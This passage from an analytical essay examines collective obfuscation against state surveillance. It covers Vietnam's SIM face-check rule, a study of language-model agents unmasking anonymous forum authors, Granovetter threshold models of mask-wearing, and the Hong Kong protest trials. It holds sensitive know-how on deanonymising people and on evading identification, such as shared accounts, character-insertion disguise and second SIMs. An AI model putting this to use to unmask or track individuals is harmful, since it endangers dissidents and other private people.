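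Vietnam went further on 15 June 2026 with a new rule, described in *Đổi thiết bị, thuê bao di động xác thực lại khuôn mặt* (2026), an article in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. When a SIM card moves to another phone, the operator has to detect the change and suspend outgoing calls and texts within two hours. Incoming calls and internet access continue. To restore service, the registered owner must either pass a face check in an app, which compares their face with official identity records, or go to a shop. If the owner does neither within 30 days, the operator can cut the number off completely and end the contract.

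The face-checking software must wrongly reject fewer than 5 per cent of rightful owners, wrongly accept only 0.01 per cent of impostors, and detect photographs, videos and 3D masks. If ten people swapped cards at random and put them in their own phones, all ten would soon be unable to make calls, and each would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the check as the card's owner. If a million people with nothing to hide bought new phones, up to 50,000 could also fail their first check. The rule doesn't detect a phone changing hands with its card inside, because the card hasn't moved.

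The same regulation made existing customers confirm that their numbers were theirs. By that morning, operators had verified more than 93 million numbers and found over 2 million used by someone other than the registered owner, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Les abonnements mobiles non vérifiés suspendus des services d'appels* (2026). Operators suspended outgoing calls and texts on about 18 million others, about 10 million of them probably inactive. Many of the 2 million were presumably used by children or elderly parents with a relative's card, so a campaign against shared identities mostly catches people with no political motive.

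Operators and websites can also recognise devices. A phone sends the network its own serial number as well as the SIM card's, so the operator can see when a card moves to another phone. Websites can combine details such as the browser version, operating system and time zone into a device fingerprint, which may be rare enough to identify one computer. If ten people log in to a shared account from ten laptops, the website could use these fingerprints to separate each person's activity without reading what they wrote.

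### Finding authors with language models

What people write can identify them even if their devices look identical. An investigator could always gather clues from someone's posts, such as a job, a home town and an unusual hobby, and look for a person who matched. This took hours per account, so few people were worth the effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tested how much of this work language models could do.

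One experiment began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

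The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists about their use of AI that Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who mentioned their past research, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves and could not be certain.

For larger tests, they built a system with four stages. First, a language model extracts revealing details from each person's posts. The system then turns these details into lists of numbers and searches for the most similar profiles. Other models compare the best candidates and choose one, or none. Finally, the system ranks its answers by confidence, so that its operator can accept only the highest-ranked ones. The table shows the share of people it found when 99 per cent of its answers had to be right.

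| Task | Candidates | Earlier method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match the same person's posts in different film forums on Reddit | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a person's Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about 0% | about a third |

In the film test, the system used only people's opinions of films, and how many people it found depended heavily on how much they had written. With the required accuracy lowered to 90 per cent, it found 3 per cent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

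A larger crowd improved protection only modestly. At 90 per cent accuracy, the system matched 68 per cent of LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts when there were 1,000 candidate accounts, and 55 per cent when there were 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would match about 45 per cent among a million. Software that recognises only writing style performs far worse with large crowds, but this system relies mainly on what people write about.

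These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident. People who linked their forum account to their LinkedIn profile were not trying to hide, and they may have revealed more than someone who was. But the researchers used models from around the end of 2025, and there are much better ones now.

Most anonymous authors would also not be on a government's list of suspects, a problem that the main tests left out. Suppose software matches 30 per cent of the authors on the list to the right person and 1 per cent to the wrong one, and also wrongly matches 1 per cent of authors who are not on the list to someone who is. Its matches would be 97 per cent correct if every author were on the list, but only 23 per cent correct if one author in 100 were.

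Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one author in 10,000 is on the list, their system could still identify at least 9 per cent of those who are, with 90 per cent of its answers right. This seems too optimistic, because the system would have to give a wrong name for no more than about one in a million authors who are not on the list, and the researchers tested it on only 5,000 such authors.

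The tests also used accounts with one owner each. If ten people write under one account, the clues in their posts may contradict each other and mislead the software, or the software may sort the posts by author, as the analyst sorted the trips.

### Disguising a text

People can try to disguise their writing. Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, made 15 altered versions of an essay by the privacy activist Eric Hughes. He used four methods, alone and in combination: translating the essay into other languages and back, paraphrasing it, having a language model rewrite it in an invented person's voice, and inserting odd characters and spellings that human readers barely notice. Standard authorship software then assigned each version to one of three writers. Its examples of Hughes's work included the original essay.

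The software attributed all seven versions without odd characters to Hughes, and all eight versions with them to another writer, Timothy May. The eight clustered together, far from everything the three men had written, so they did not closely resemble May's writing either. On the software's scale of difference, the version with only odd characters was 2.67 from May's nearest text and 2.79 from Hughes's nearest, whereas a version that had only been translated was 0.43 from the original.

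Dilworth infers that if many people used the method, their texts would resemble one another and so hide each author, as happens with traffic on Tor. This is plausible, but he altered only one man's essay, so the experiment doesn't show that texts by different people would become hard to tell apart. If only a few people used the method, the odd characters would make them stand out. Dilworth also acknowledges that a platform can easily strip the characters out. The method leaves the content unchanged, so a system like the one Lermen and colleagues built could still use whatever the author has revealed about their life.

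### Answering for the others

People who share an identity also depend on each other's behaviour. If each of ten users has a 2 per cent chance in a year of doing something that makes the police investigate their shared card, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them will. With 50 users, the chance is 64 per cent. The risk is also unequal if one person registered the card, because the police will go to that person first and the others may never hear about it.

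A government may not care which of the people sharing a card committed an offense. Dingledine and Mathewson warn that a network with a bad reputation attracts powerful attackers who are willing to expose every user to catch a few. Similarly, a state prepared to punish everyone who used a card can treat the anonymity set, the group of people who might have committed the offense, as a list of people to arrest.

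An informer can do even more damage. Suppose one member of a group has done something illegal, and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance of being an informer who knows who did it. Without an informer, the police can only guess who is responsible.

| People sharing the identity | Chance of an informer among the others | Chance that the police name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 51% |
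| 5 | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% |
| 20 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |

The safest size in this example is about ten. Beyond that, each new member adds little cover and the same extra risk of betrayal.

Hector Monsegur, a prominent Anonymous hacker known as Sabu, became an FBI informer after his arrest in June 2011. For months he kept talking to other hackers online while agents monitored the conversations. Jeremy Hammond, one of the people he helped to catch, received a ten-year prison sentence.

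The table assumes that members know what the others have done. This is often true of people who swap cards in a room or plan an attack together, but Tor's users are mostly strangers to each other, so one who goes to the police can reveal little about the rest. An informer who runs some of Tor's servers is more dangerous, particularly if they control the servers at both ends of a connection and can match the timing of the traffic.

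## Getting enough people to take part

Two people can encrypt their messages without anyone else's help, as Dingledine and Mathewson note, but collective obfuscation can't protect anyone until enough people join.

Suppose the police at a march can stop only 20 masked people. If ten people wear masks, the police can stop all of them. If 100 do, each has a one in five chance of being stopped, and if 10,000 do, the chance is one in 500. The last person to put on a mask risks very little, but only because others put theirs on when there were still few enough for the police to stop them all. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which the group would be better off if enough members acted, but each member may do better by waiting.

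The incentive to take part depends on the method. False reports that make a tip line useless protect everyone a caller might have named, including people who never sent a false report. People are therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. Masks and matching clothes mostly protect the people who wear them. A bare-faced marcher among thousands of masked ones may be worse off than if nobody had worn a mask, because if the police want to question somebody about a broken window, he is the one they can identify. The main difficulty with masks is getting the first few hundred people to wear them, after which joining may be safer than staying out.

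### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave the standard account of how such a group grows or fails to grow. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must join before that person will. His main example was a riot, which becomes less risky to join as it gets bigger because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

The same reasoning applies to masks. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 puts on a mask without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then does the same, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are wearing masks. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still put on a mask, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people, so only one person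 would wear one. The two crowds differ by one person, but Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

Chance can therefore decide the outcome. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 gathering at random in a city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody willing to go first. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. More than half of the crowds end up with one participant or none, though they all come from the same population.

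Real people are less predictable than this, which may help. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between crowds. For example, somebody who puts on a mask on impulse can bring in others who were waiting for one more person to join.

Granovetter writes the process as

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower. Growth stops when the two are equal. He also tried bell-shaped distributions of thresholds with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. If the thresholds are close together, only about six people join. Once their standard deviation passes about 12.2, nearly everyone does, because a more varied crowd contains enough people who are willing to go early.

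### Bans and exemplary arrests

A ban on masks raises thresholds, because people then risk a penalty for wearing one. The ban's effect depends heavily on its timing. The table applies Granovetter's equation to an invented crowd with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points. It assumes people take their masks off if too few others are wearing them.

| How much the ban raises everyone's threshold | Share wearing masks if the ban comes first | Share wearing masks if everyone already wore one |
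|---|---|---|
| No ban | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 3 points | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5 points | 4% | nearly 100% |
| 10 points | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 50 points | 0% | 0% |

A government that acts early can stop masks from spreading by raising thresholds a little over 4 points. If it waits until everyone wears one, it has to raise them by about 46 points. In *Modeling revolutions in networked societies*, Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer (2025) found a similar asymmetry in a model of the Tunisian uprising, where the authorities needed harsher repression to regain control once people had mobilised than they did before.

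A few arrests can stop mask-wearing from spreading, even without a change in the law. In the example with thresholds from 0 to 99, suppose the police detain the person with threshold 10 before anyone puts on a mask. Ten people will still put one on, but the next person won't until eleven others have, so the spread stops there. The police can't see thresholds, but the people who cover up first are likely to have the lowest ones, and they are also the easiest to spot. *Relational tactics and trust in high-risk activism* (Ho, 2024) reports that police in Hong Kong stopped young people in black clothes on their way to rallies. News of an arrest may also frighten other people, which raises their thresholds, or anger them, which lowers their thresholds. The threshold model doesn't predict which is more likely.

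Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled the government's choices as well. Each citizen has a level of dissent, between 0 and 1, that they would like to express, and a boldness β. The state tolerates dissent up to a limit τ, has a level of surveillance ν, and imposes a penalty of severity ψ on anyone it observes going over the limit. If the penalty is the same for every offence, a sufficiently bold citizen defies the state when their desired dissent is above

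(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

and otherwise stays within the limit. With a boldness of 2, a limit of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 1, citizens who want to express more than 0.6 defy the state. Raising the severity to 1.5 moves that cut-off to 0.92. If obfuscation instead reduces surveillance to 0.1, the cut-off falls to 0.45 and more people speak out.

A flat penalty therefore silences moderates and leaves only the most committed. This would make a masked crowd a worse place to hide, because a mask would then mark its wearer as the kind of person the police most want to find. If surveillance is imperfect and penalties grow with the offence, the model predicts roughly the opposite, with moderates carrying on as before and the most committed toning down what they do.

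Daymude and colleagues also simulated a state that adjusts its policy by trial and error every few days or weeks. In one run with 100,000 citizens, punishing everyone was too expensive at first, so the state came to tolerate all dissent. It then tolerated less and less as people complied, and raised penalties once few were left to punish. If citizens were bold enough and wanted a moderate amount of dissent, the state almost never found a policy that suppressed them. The researchers conclude that people who are willing to withstand punishment early on can deter a state from going further.

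Their main model, however, leaves out safety in numbers because its citizens decide without watching one another. In preliminary simulations, the researchers let neighbours influence each other's opinions, but a small, bold minority still failed to set off wider defiance.

### Hidden preferences and sudden cascades

People usually don't know each other's thresholds, and under a government that punishes dissent they have good reason to hide their own. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting something one privately dislikes. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. The rewards for joining the opposition grow with its size, so a government can have everybody's public support while many people privately want it gone. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody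 joins the opposition as long as people expect less than 20 per cent to support it, but everyone eventually joins if they come to expect more.

Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who later replaced him, told close associates that the Shah would survive the protests. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran gives a similar explanation for the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe.

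A movement's growth can also depend on how turnout compares with expectations. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's analysis of protests in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. In her account, a small protest can grow explosively if it is larger than people expected, because it reveals how much opposition there is. If people expect a large protest and turnout falls modestly short, the movement can collapse.

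Masks could help start a cascade by letting people show their numbers without revealing who they are. Cascades are hard to predict in a particular country, because researchers can't see the preferences that people successfully hide. Kuran warns that a revolution looks inevitable afterwards partly because it exposes conflicts that nobody could see before.

One experiment contradicts the idea that people are more willing to protest when they expect others to. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked 1,234 students in Hong Kong to guess what share of the students in the study planned to join the annual march on 1 July 2016. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two-thirds of the students that the true figure was 17 per cent.

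| Student's first guess | Marched, if not told the true figure | Marched, if told |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Too high | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students were less likely to march after learning that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely to march after learning that fewer planned to. Cantoni and colleagues suggest this may be because students left the effort to others, feared a harsher crackdown on a bigger march, or wanted to prove their commitment by attending a small one.

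The percentages imply that only 37 of the students marched, and the 0.9 per cent represents a single person, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Cantoni and colleagues expect this pattern mainly in long-running movements under partly democratic governments. They think threshold models may fit better where a single protest will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. Threshold models should also fit masks better than marches, because each additional mask directly protects the other wearers, whereas a student at a legal march in 2016 needed such protection much less.

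### The exposed middle stage

Narayanan and Möser suggest that obfuscation has a life cycle with three stages. At first it has few users and little effect, so hardly anyone notices it. As more people use it, it becomes more visible and makes the data noticeably worse, which gives the company or government running the system both a reason and an opportunity to suppress it. Once enough people have joined, public pressure makes suppression difficult, and the authorities come to accept obfuscation.

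They propose two strategies to keep the dangerous middle stage as short as possible. Users should hide the obfuscation for as long as they can, by social as well as technical means. Once they can't hide it, they should make it as visible as possible and campaign for its acceptance.

Narayanan and Möser present the life cycle as a conjecture. Their main evidence is one episode, the "Nymwars", in which Google and other companies tried to forbid pseudonyms on social networks. Google gave in after a large public backlash, but it needed people to keep using its network, and a government doesn't depend on its citizens in that way. Large numbers may not be enough, since Vietnam enforced its SIM registration rules against millions of users.

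Acceptance may also be temporary. Daymude and colleagues mention two products that met early and widespread opposition: Green Dam, filtering software that China promoted in 2009, and Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that records a user's screen. The backlash delayed both considerably, but they later returned in modified forms.

The advice to hide at first suits some methods much better than others. A browser extension can spread to thousands of computers before a search company notices. Masks are visible from the first day, so people who wear them enter the middle stage immediately. They can shorten that stage only by arriving in large numbers at once, which they can't plan without trusting one another.

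### Trust among masked strangers

Police officers can infiltrate a masked crowd by wearing masks themselves. Ho interviewed 28 activists and eight supporters of the Hong Kong protests of 2019–20 about how they decided whom to trust. Protesters knew that undercover officers, whom they called "ghosts", dressed like them. The clothes that hid protesters from cameras also kept them from checking who was standing next to them.

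Strangers did cooperate, but mostly in brief encounters where neither side needed to know much about the other. Volunteer first aiders formed teams for a day without learning each other's names. Supporters left helmets and gas masks for anyone to take, which reduced the risk for both giver and taker but wasted a lot of equipment. Drivers whom protesters called "school buses" took people away from clashes. The police were known to use decoy cars, so passengers took a risk by getting in. They usually rode in silence and got out at a well-known place rather than at home. One driver brought his wife because he thought protesters would trust him more.

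Riskier work required people who knew each other. One activist told Ho that it took at least six people to vandalise a shop, because some had to hold umbrellas to block the cameras. Activists who fought the police needed lookouts. Teams typically consisted of friends, classmates or neighbours, and the ten that Ho's interviewees described in detail had between six and twelve members. Only three of the 28 activists belonged to no team, and even they usually recognised people at the scene. But Ho found his interviewees through personal introductions, so he was less likely to meet people who had come alone and stayed anonymous.

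A single arrest could break up one of these teams, but not a crowd of strangers. Protesters widely believed that the authorities released some prisoners on condition that they inform on their friends, so many teams stopped working together as soon as the police arrested one member, whether or not that person had agreed to inform. A team of nine could break up this way without the police identifying the other eight.

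Protesters had to choose between these risks. Strangers can give each other cover by dressing alike, without needing to trust each other, but they can't easily plan anything difficult together. Friends can plan difficult actions, but any of them can name the others.

### Cover that nobody has to organise

People adopt some forms of cover for reasons unrelated to surveillance, so they don't have to decide whether to resist it. They wear scarves in winter because it is cold, and masks in a pandemic because they don't want to get ill. If an app has strong privacy settings by default, most users will probably keep them. Nobody has to be the first to dissent, and there is no list of organisers for the police to find.

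Even a small number of such people can set off a cascade. In the invented crowd from the table, a ban that raised thresholds by 10 points kept masks down to 1 per cent. But if 8 per cent of the crowd cover their faces because of the cold, and neither the police nor the other marchers can tell why, nearly everyone ends up covered.

Bitcoin offers some evidence that people prefer methods that don't require agreement. According to Narayanan and Möser, the most common techniques include using a new pseudonym for every payment, which people can do alone. Users have been slower to adopt techniques proposed later, which the researchers attribute partly to the need for coordination. Some users who want to mix their coins with other people's now pay others to take part, through markets that match the two groups.

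Ordinary activities can also outlast open protest. Ho expected online crowdfunding and shopping at businesses that support the movement to continue in Hong Kong after street protests stopped, because both are fairly anonymous and shopping looks non-political. He added that they can achieve only so much.

This kind of cover is hard to control. People stop wearing scarves in spring, and a company can change a default setting for all its users at once, perhaps because a government has told it to. And if people cover their faces because it is cold, nobody can tell from the number of covered faces how many oppose the government, and a protester hidden by a scarf can't be recognized as one by the person beside her.

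## Hong Kong, 2019 to 2026

Protests broke out in Hong Kong in June 2019 over a bill that would have let the city send criminal suspects to mainland China for trial. The government later withdrew the bill, but by then protesters were also demanding democracy and an independent inquiry into the police, and some had begun to fight officers and damage property. Protesters combined masks, matching clothes, shared accounts and anonymous train tickets. The trials that followed left an unusually detailed record of what happened to those the police caught.

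### Masks, cash tickets and spare SIM cards

On 12 June, when police fired tear gas and rubber bullets, many people in the crowd wore masks, goggles, helmets and caps. Hong Kong Free Press, a local news site, reported that they wore this gear to protect themselves from police weapons and to be harder to identify. Long queues formed at metro ticket machines because protesters were paying cash instead of using Octopus, the stored-value card most residents carry. They turned off location tracking and deleted messages and photographs when they got home. Many opponents of the bill had been using a wilting bauhinia, the city's emblem, as their profile picture, but some took it down because they had begun to fear it would attract the authorities' attention.

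Over the summer, black clothes became the usual dress. Front-line protesters held up umbrellas to block cameras and shone lasers into them.

Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues asked protesters how they hid their identities online (*Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, 2021). Between December 2019 and July 2020, they contacted more than 60 people and interviewed 11, seven of whom had been on the front line. Interviewees described carrying a second phone with a separate SIM card and keeping protest chats apart from their ordinary ones. Sometimes several people shared one account to appear to be one person.

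Protesters organised mainly on Telegram, a messaging app that lets users hide their phone numbers from one another. One interviewee explained that protesters avoided Signal, which has stronger encryption, because it made no sense to cover your face at a protest and then give out your phone number. Public Telegram groups had up to 50,000 members, and everyone interviewed assumed that the police were monitoring them. Protesters still used them to vote on where to go next, and these polls often drew several thousand votes. They felt that voting spread the risk of arrest across everyone who took part, since no single person was publicly leading the crowd.

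Protesters worried most about what the police would find on the phone of an arrested friend. People at home followed a protester's live location or expected regular messages. Some protesters scheduled a message that would send itself unless they got back in time to cancel it. If somebody went silent, the group's administrator removed them and remotely deleted the group's messages from their phone. Albrecht and colleagues point out that remote deletion works only while the seized phone can receive and process the request, which becomes less likely as the police learn of the trick. The shared locations created a record that could show protesters had been where they were not allowed to be.

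Telegram's group chats could not be end-to-end encrypted, though one interviewee believed they could. Telegram could read the messages on its servers, so protesters relied on the company being out of reach of the Hong Kong authorities. The interviews show that people used these methods, but a sample of 11 volunteers willing to discuss technology can't show how common the methods were or how many arrests they prevented.

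### Face recognition in 2019

Protesters feared that Hong Kong would become like Xinjiang, the Chinese region known for its pervasive surveillance. In August 2019 a crowd in Kowloon sawed down new "smart" lampposts, which the government said could not recognise faces. In October Bloomberg reported that, for at least three years, the police had had access to software that could match faces in video with a database. Bloomberg could not establish whether they used it on protesters.

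Judging by later documents, the police were probably not matching faces live across the city at the time. They piloted face recognition on a street at the mainland border in the last quarter of 2024, according to Biometric Update. In February 2026 a government paper still listed only crowd-size analysis and number-plate reading as examples of what the main camera network's AI could do. Detectives in 2019 may still have run individual pictures through face-recognition software. But in the riot cases described here, the known evidence came from arrests at the scene, people's belongings and video, and no report of these cases mentions a face-recognition match.

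### The mask ban

On 4 October 2019 the government used a colonial-era emergency law to ban face coverings at public gatherings. From midnight, anyone who wore one likely to prevent identification, without a reasonable excuse, risked up to a year in prison. The regulation also let police order people to uncover their faces, and remove the covering by force if they refused.

Protesters kept wearing masks after the ban. This combined obfuscation with open mass defiance, because they were visibly breaking the law but were hard to identify. The government had waited four months, until masks were normal, and in the threshold model a ban that late has to be much harsher than an early one to work. The outcome fits that prediction, although the ban was also a new grievance and may have brought some people onto the streets.

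The courts took over a year to settle whether the mask ban was legal. In November 2019 the Court of First Instance struck it down. In April 2020 the Court of Appeal restored it for unauthorised gatherings, but not for lawful meetings and marches. On 21 December 2020, in *Kwok Wing Hang*, the Court of Final Appeal upheld it for lawful meetings and marches as well. The police power to remove masks in public places remained void because the government had not appealed that point.

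The Hong Kong Department of Justice, which won the case, set out the court's reasons in its *Summary of Judgment* (2020). The judges accepted that masks embolden both peaceful and violent protesters, and that a ban would help police identify and prosecute lawbreakers. They thought the ban had to cover lawful marches because it was meant to prevent violence, and a peaceful march can quickly turn violent. They also regarded the ban as a relatively minor restriction on rights, since people could still demonstrate with their faces uncovered.

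That last reason assumes that a demonstrator with an uncovered face has little to fear, which many protesters disputed. The court and the protesters more or less agreed that masks emboldened people, because the safety of being masked in a large crowd persuaded cautious people to join.

By the time of the ruling, a July 2020 health regulation required masks in public places because of COVID-19. As Ma notes in *Hong Kong* (2021), the court considered this irrelevant to the appeals and did not decide whether obeying the health rule was a reasonable excuse for breaking the mask ban. In principle, a protester could have broken the ban by wearing a mask and the health rule by removing it. Few people faced this conflict, because the pandemic and the national security law that Beijing imposed in June 2020 had largely ended street protest.

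### How shared clothing became part of the offence

The much older law on rioting mattered more to most defendants than the mask ban. Under that law, a gathering of three or more people is unlawful if they behave in a disorderly, intimidating, insulting or provocative way that is likely to make others fear a breach of the peace. It becomes a riot once any participant commits such a breach. Everyone who "takes part" can go to prison for up to ten years, so the trials centred on what counted as taking part.

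At first judges read them narrowly. A Hong Kong Free Press review of judgments found that courts convicted only 6 of 25 people in the first eight trials in which defendants pleaded not guilty. Five of the six had taken a direct part in violence or arson. The sixth, in full protest gear, had run from the police while a companion attacked an officer. Some of the 19 people acquitted had also worn black clothes, helmets or gas masks, but no evidence proved that they had joined in. One of the judges, Sham Siu-man, said that the colour of people's clothes was a matter of personal preference (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Dressing alike was working as protesters had hoped, because prosecutors who could show that someone in the crowd had been violent often could not show that the defendant had done anything.

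The government then asked the higher courts to clarify the law. It first succeeded on 25 March 2021, when the Court of Appeal, ruling on a case in which a judge had acquitted three people, held that joint enterprise applied to rioting. Under this doctrine, people who carry out a crime together are all guilty of it, regardless of who commits the physical act. The court said that merely being present was not enough, but that anyone who actively encouraged or promoted a riot was as guilty as those who fought. It added that even someone who was never at the scene could be convicted as a participant. Between April and October, courts convicted 25 people of rioting, 16 of them without direct evidence of any violent or threatening act.

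On 4 November 2021 the Court of Final Appeal overturned part of this decision. It held that the basic form of joint enterprise did not apply, so a person had to be at the scene to be guilty of taking part. Those who helped from elsewhere could still be guilty as accessories, conspirators or inciters, and faced the same maximum penalties. The Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Summary of Judicial Decision* (2021) includes in this group people who fund a riot, supply materials for it or encourage it on social media. Someone who drives participants away can be guilty of assisting an offender, so the volunteer drivers known as "school buses" risked prosecution.

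For people at the scene, the court defined "taking part" as committing a breach of the peace, or facilitating, assisting or encouraging others who do so. Mere presence is still not a crime, but the court said that little activity is needed to turn presence into encouragement. Drawing on older case law, it said that people could encourage rioters by words or signals, and even by "wearing the badge or ensign of the rioters".

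Wearing what the rioters wore could now itself count as encouraging the riot. Items such as helmets, goggles, respirators and laser pointers, along with the time and place of the arrest, could support an inference that their owner had taken part. Prosecutors still had to prove that the defendant intended to take part, but judges could infer this from conduct. The court added that a riot continues while participants refuse to leave, even if the violence comes and goes, and that people who arrive late can be guilty.

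Black clothes still did not help identify which marcher had thrown a petrol bomb, but they could now help separate protesters from bystanders. In an invented example, suppose 80 per cent of the people supporting a riot wear black, as do 10 per cent of the residents walking past. Black clothing then has a likelihood ratio of 8, or three bits of evidence that its wearer supported the riot.

Hong Kong Free Press found that by February 2023, after the top court's ruling, courts had convicted 154 of 208 defendants who had initially pleaded not guilty. These convictions were for facilitating, assisting or encouraging a riot, or intending to. Judges held that 145 had encouraged others by wearing clothing or protective gear similar to that of fellow protesters. Six had brought medical supplies such as saline solution, which protesters used to rinse tear gas from their eyes. The figure of 145 combines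 clothes with gear, so it doesn't show how many people the courts would have convicted for black clothes alone.

The change in the law was probably the main reason for the rise in convictions, but perhaps not the only one. The cases that reached court later included mass arrests during some of the worst clashes. The activist Brian Kern, who was at many of the protests and tracks the trials, also blames pressure on judges. He writes in *The Hong Kong Riot Trials* that newspapers owned by the Communist Party campaigned against Judge Sham, who retired early and moved to Britain.

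Prosecutors also reopened acquittals. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ordered new trials for four people whom Sham had cleared. It held that he had given too little weight to the possibility that one defendant's clothing and actions had encouraged rioters, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong court orders retrial for ‘wrongful’ acquittal of 2019 riot defendants* (2023). Three of the four then pleaded guilty. A court convicted the fourth, Jackie Chen, in March 2025. She was a social worker who had gone to protests to mediate between the crowd and the police.

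The latest known case of this kind ended in a conviction in June 2026, nearly seven years after the arrest. Police had arrested Alice Tong, then a student, in Wan Chai on the night of 31 August 2019, and a judge cleared her of rioting in 2021. In 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld her acquittal on a separate charge of carrying a laser pointer as an offensive weapon, but called the rioting acquittal "perverse" and told the judge to reconsider it. Tong did not testify. According to Brian Wong's *Ex-law student convicted after court reverses acquittal of 2019 riot charge*, the judge found "overwhelming" circumstantial evidence that she had encouraged others by being there. She had dressed all in black, tried to flee, and carried a gas mask, goggles, an umbrella and a hiking stick.

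Appeal judges haven't always sided with the government. They upheld Democratic Party chairman Lo Kin-hei's acquittal on a charge of unlawful assembly because they did not find the verdict perverse, according to Wong's *Hong Kong court upholds acquittal of Democratic Party chairman in protest case*.

### How many people the state punished

The numbers come from three kinds of source. The police count arrests and charges. The Witness, an independent court-reporting site, counts riot cases from the trials. Kern starts with The Witness's data but leaves out 13 members of a mob that attacked protesters and passers-by, because he counts only people he regards as political prisoners.

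| What was counted | Number | Up to | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests connected with the protests | 10,279 | October 2022 | Police |
| People prosecuted for any offence | 2,899 | October 2022 | Police |
| People charged with rioting | 765 | October 2022 | Police |
| People charged with rioting | 842 | June 2024 | The Witness |
| People convicted of rioting | 655 | June 2024 | The Witness |
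| Protesters convicted of rioting | 661 | June 2026 | Kern |

The Witness counted 83 acquittals and 396 convictions after a not-guilty plea, though the second figure comes from a breakdown that differs slightly from its own total. Courts therefore convicted about 83 per cent of the people who contested a riot charge, compared with 24 per cent in the first eight trials. Kern puts the median prison sentence at just under four years. He also estimates that about 85 per cent of the protesters convicted of rioting were convicted on circumstantial evidence, but he has not read all the verdicts, so this figure is less reliable than the conviction counts.

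Arrests and prosecutions were few compared with the number of marchers. Organisers estimated that 1.7 million people attended the march on 18 August 2019, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). All the arrests over more than three years equal 0.6 per cent of that figure, and all the prosecutions equal 0.17 per cent.

These percentages don't measure a marcher's risk of arrest, because the organisers' figure may be much too high and nobody knows how many different people joined at least one protest over the months. The risk also varied widely. Someone who marched peacefully through the city centre one Sunday was hardly ever in danger of a riot charge, but people who stayed in the street to face the police at night were at much higher risk. Well-known people could not hide even at peaceful marches. Prosecutors charged seven veteran democrats with organising the one on 18 August, although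 the courts eventually cleared them of that charge.

Most of those arrested never went to court, which suggests that the crowds exceeded the state's enforcement capacity, at least for a time. By early January 2020 the police had arrested about 7,000 people and charged fewer than a sixth of them. By October 2022 they had arrested more people and prosecuted 28 per cent of the total. In March 2023 the police commissioner was still promising to announce what would happen to about 6,000 others who had been arrested.

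The state partly made up for its limited capacity by taking longer. The courts divided 96 people arrested in one place into 11 trials, the last of which ended four years after the arrests. The wait was itself a punishment for defendants. Kern describes a flight controller named Marco, whom police arrested in August 2020 over events in July 2019. He left his job, opened a lunch shop that later closed, and had two bank accounts shut down before a court convicted him in December 2024, 52 months after his arrest. He received a 31-month prison sentence.

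### On the spot, from footage and from phones

The police arrested most of the known riot defendants at the scene. On 29 September 2019 they surrounded and arrested 96 people on two roads near the government's headquarters. The courts convicted 95 of them, and the other fled. On 18 November the police arrested 213 people in Yau Ma Tei, near a university where officers were besieging protesters. The courts tried 206 of them and convicted 200.

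Kern attributes another 112 riot convictions to the siege, mostly of people police caught trying to escape. Together, the two events account for 407 convictions, about three-fifths of all the riot convictions of protesters. Masks could do little to protect people the police had surrounded, because officers didn't need to recognise their faces to arrest them.

The Witness found that prosecutors had presented no evidence that 195 of the 200 people convicted over the Yau Ma Tei arrests had been violent. Courts noted dark or black clothes in only 53 of the 200 cases, and protective gear such as gloves, masks or umbrellas in 98. Many of the defendants would therefore have been no safer in ordinary clothes. Judges convicted them for being there at that time, reasoning that an innocent passer-by would have avoided the area in those circumstances.

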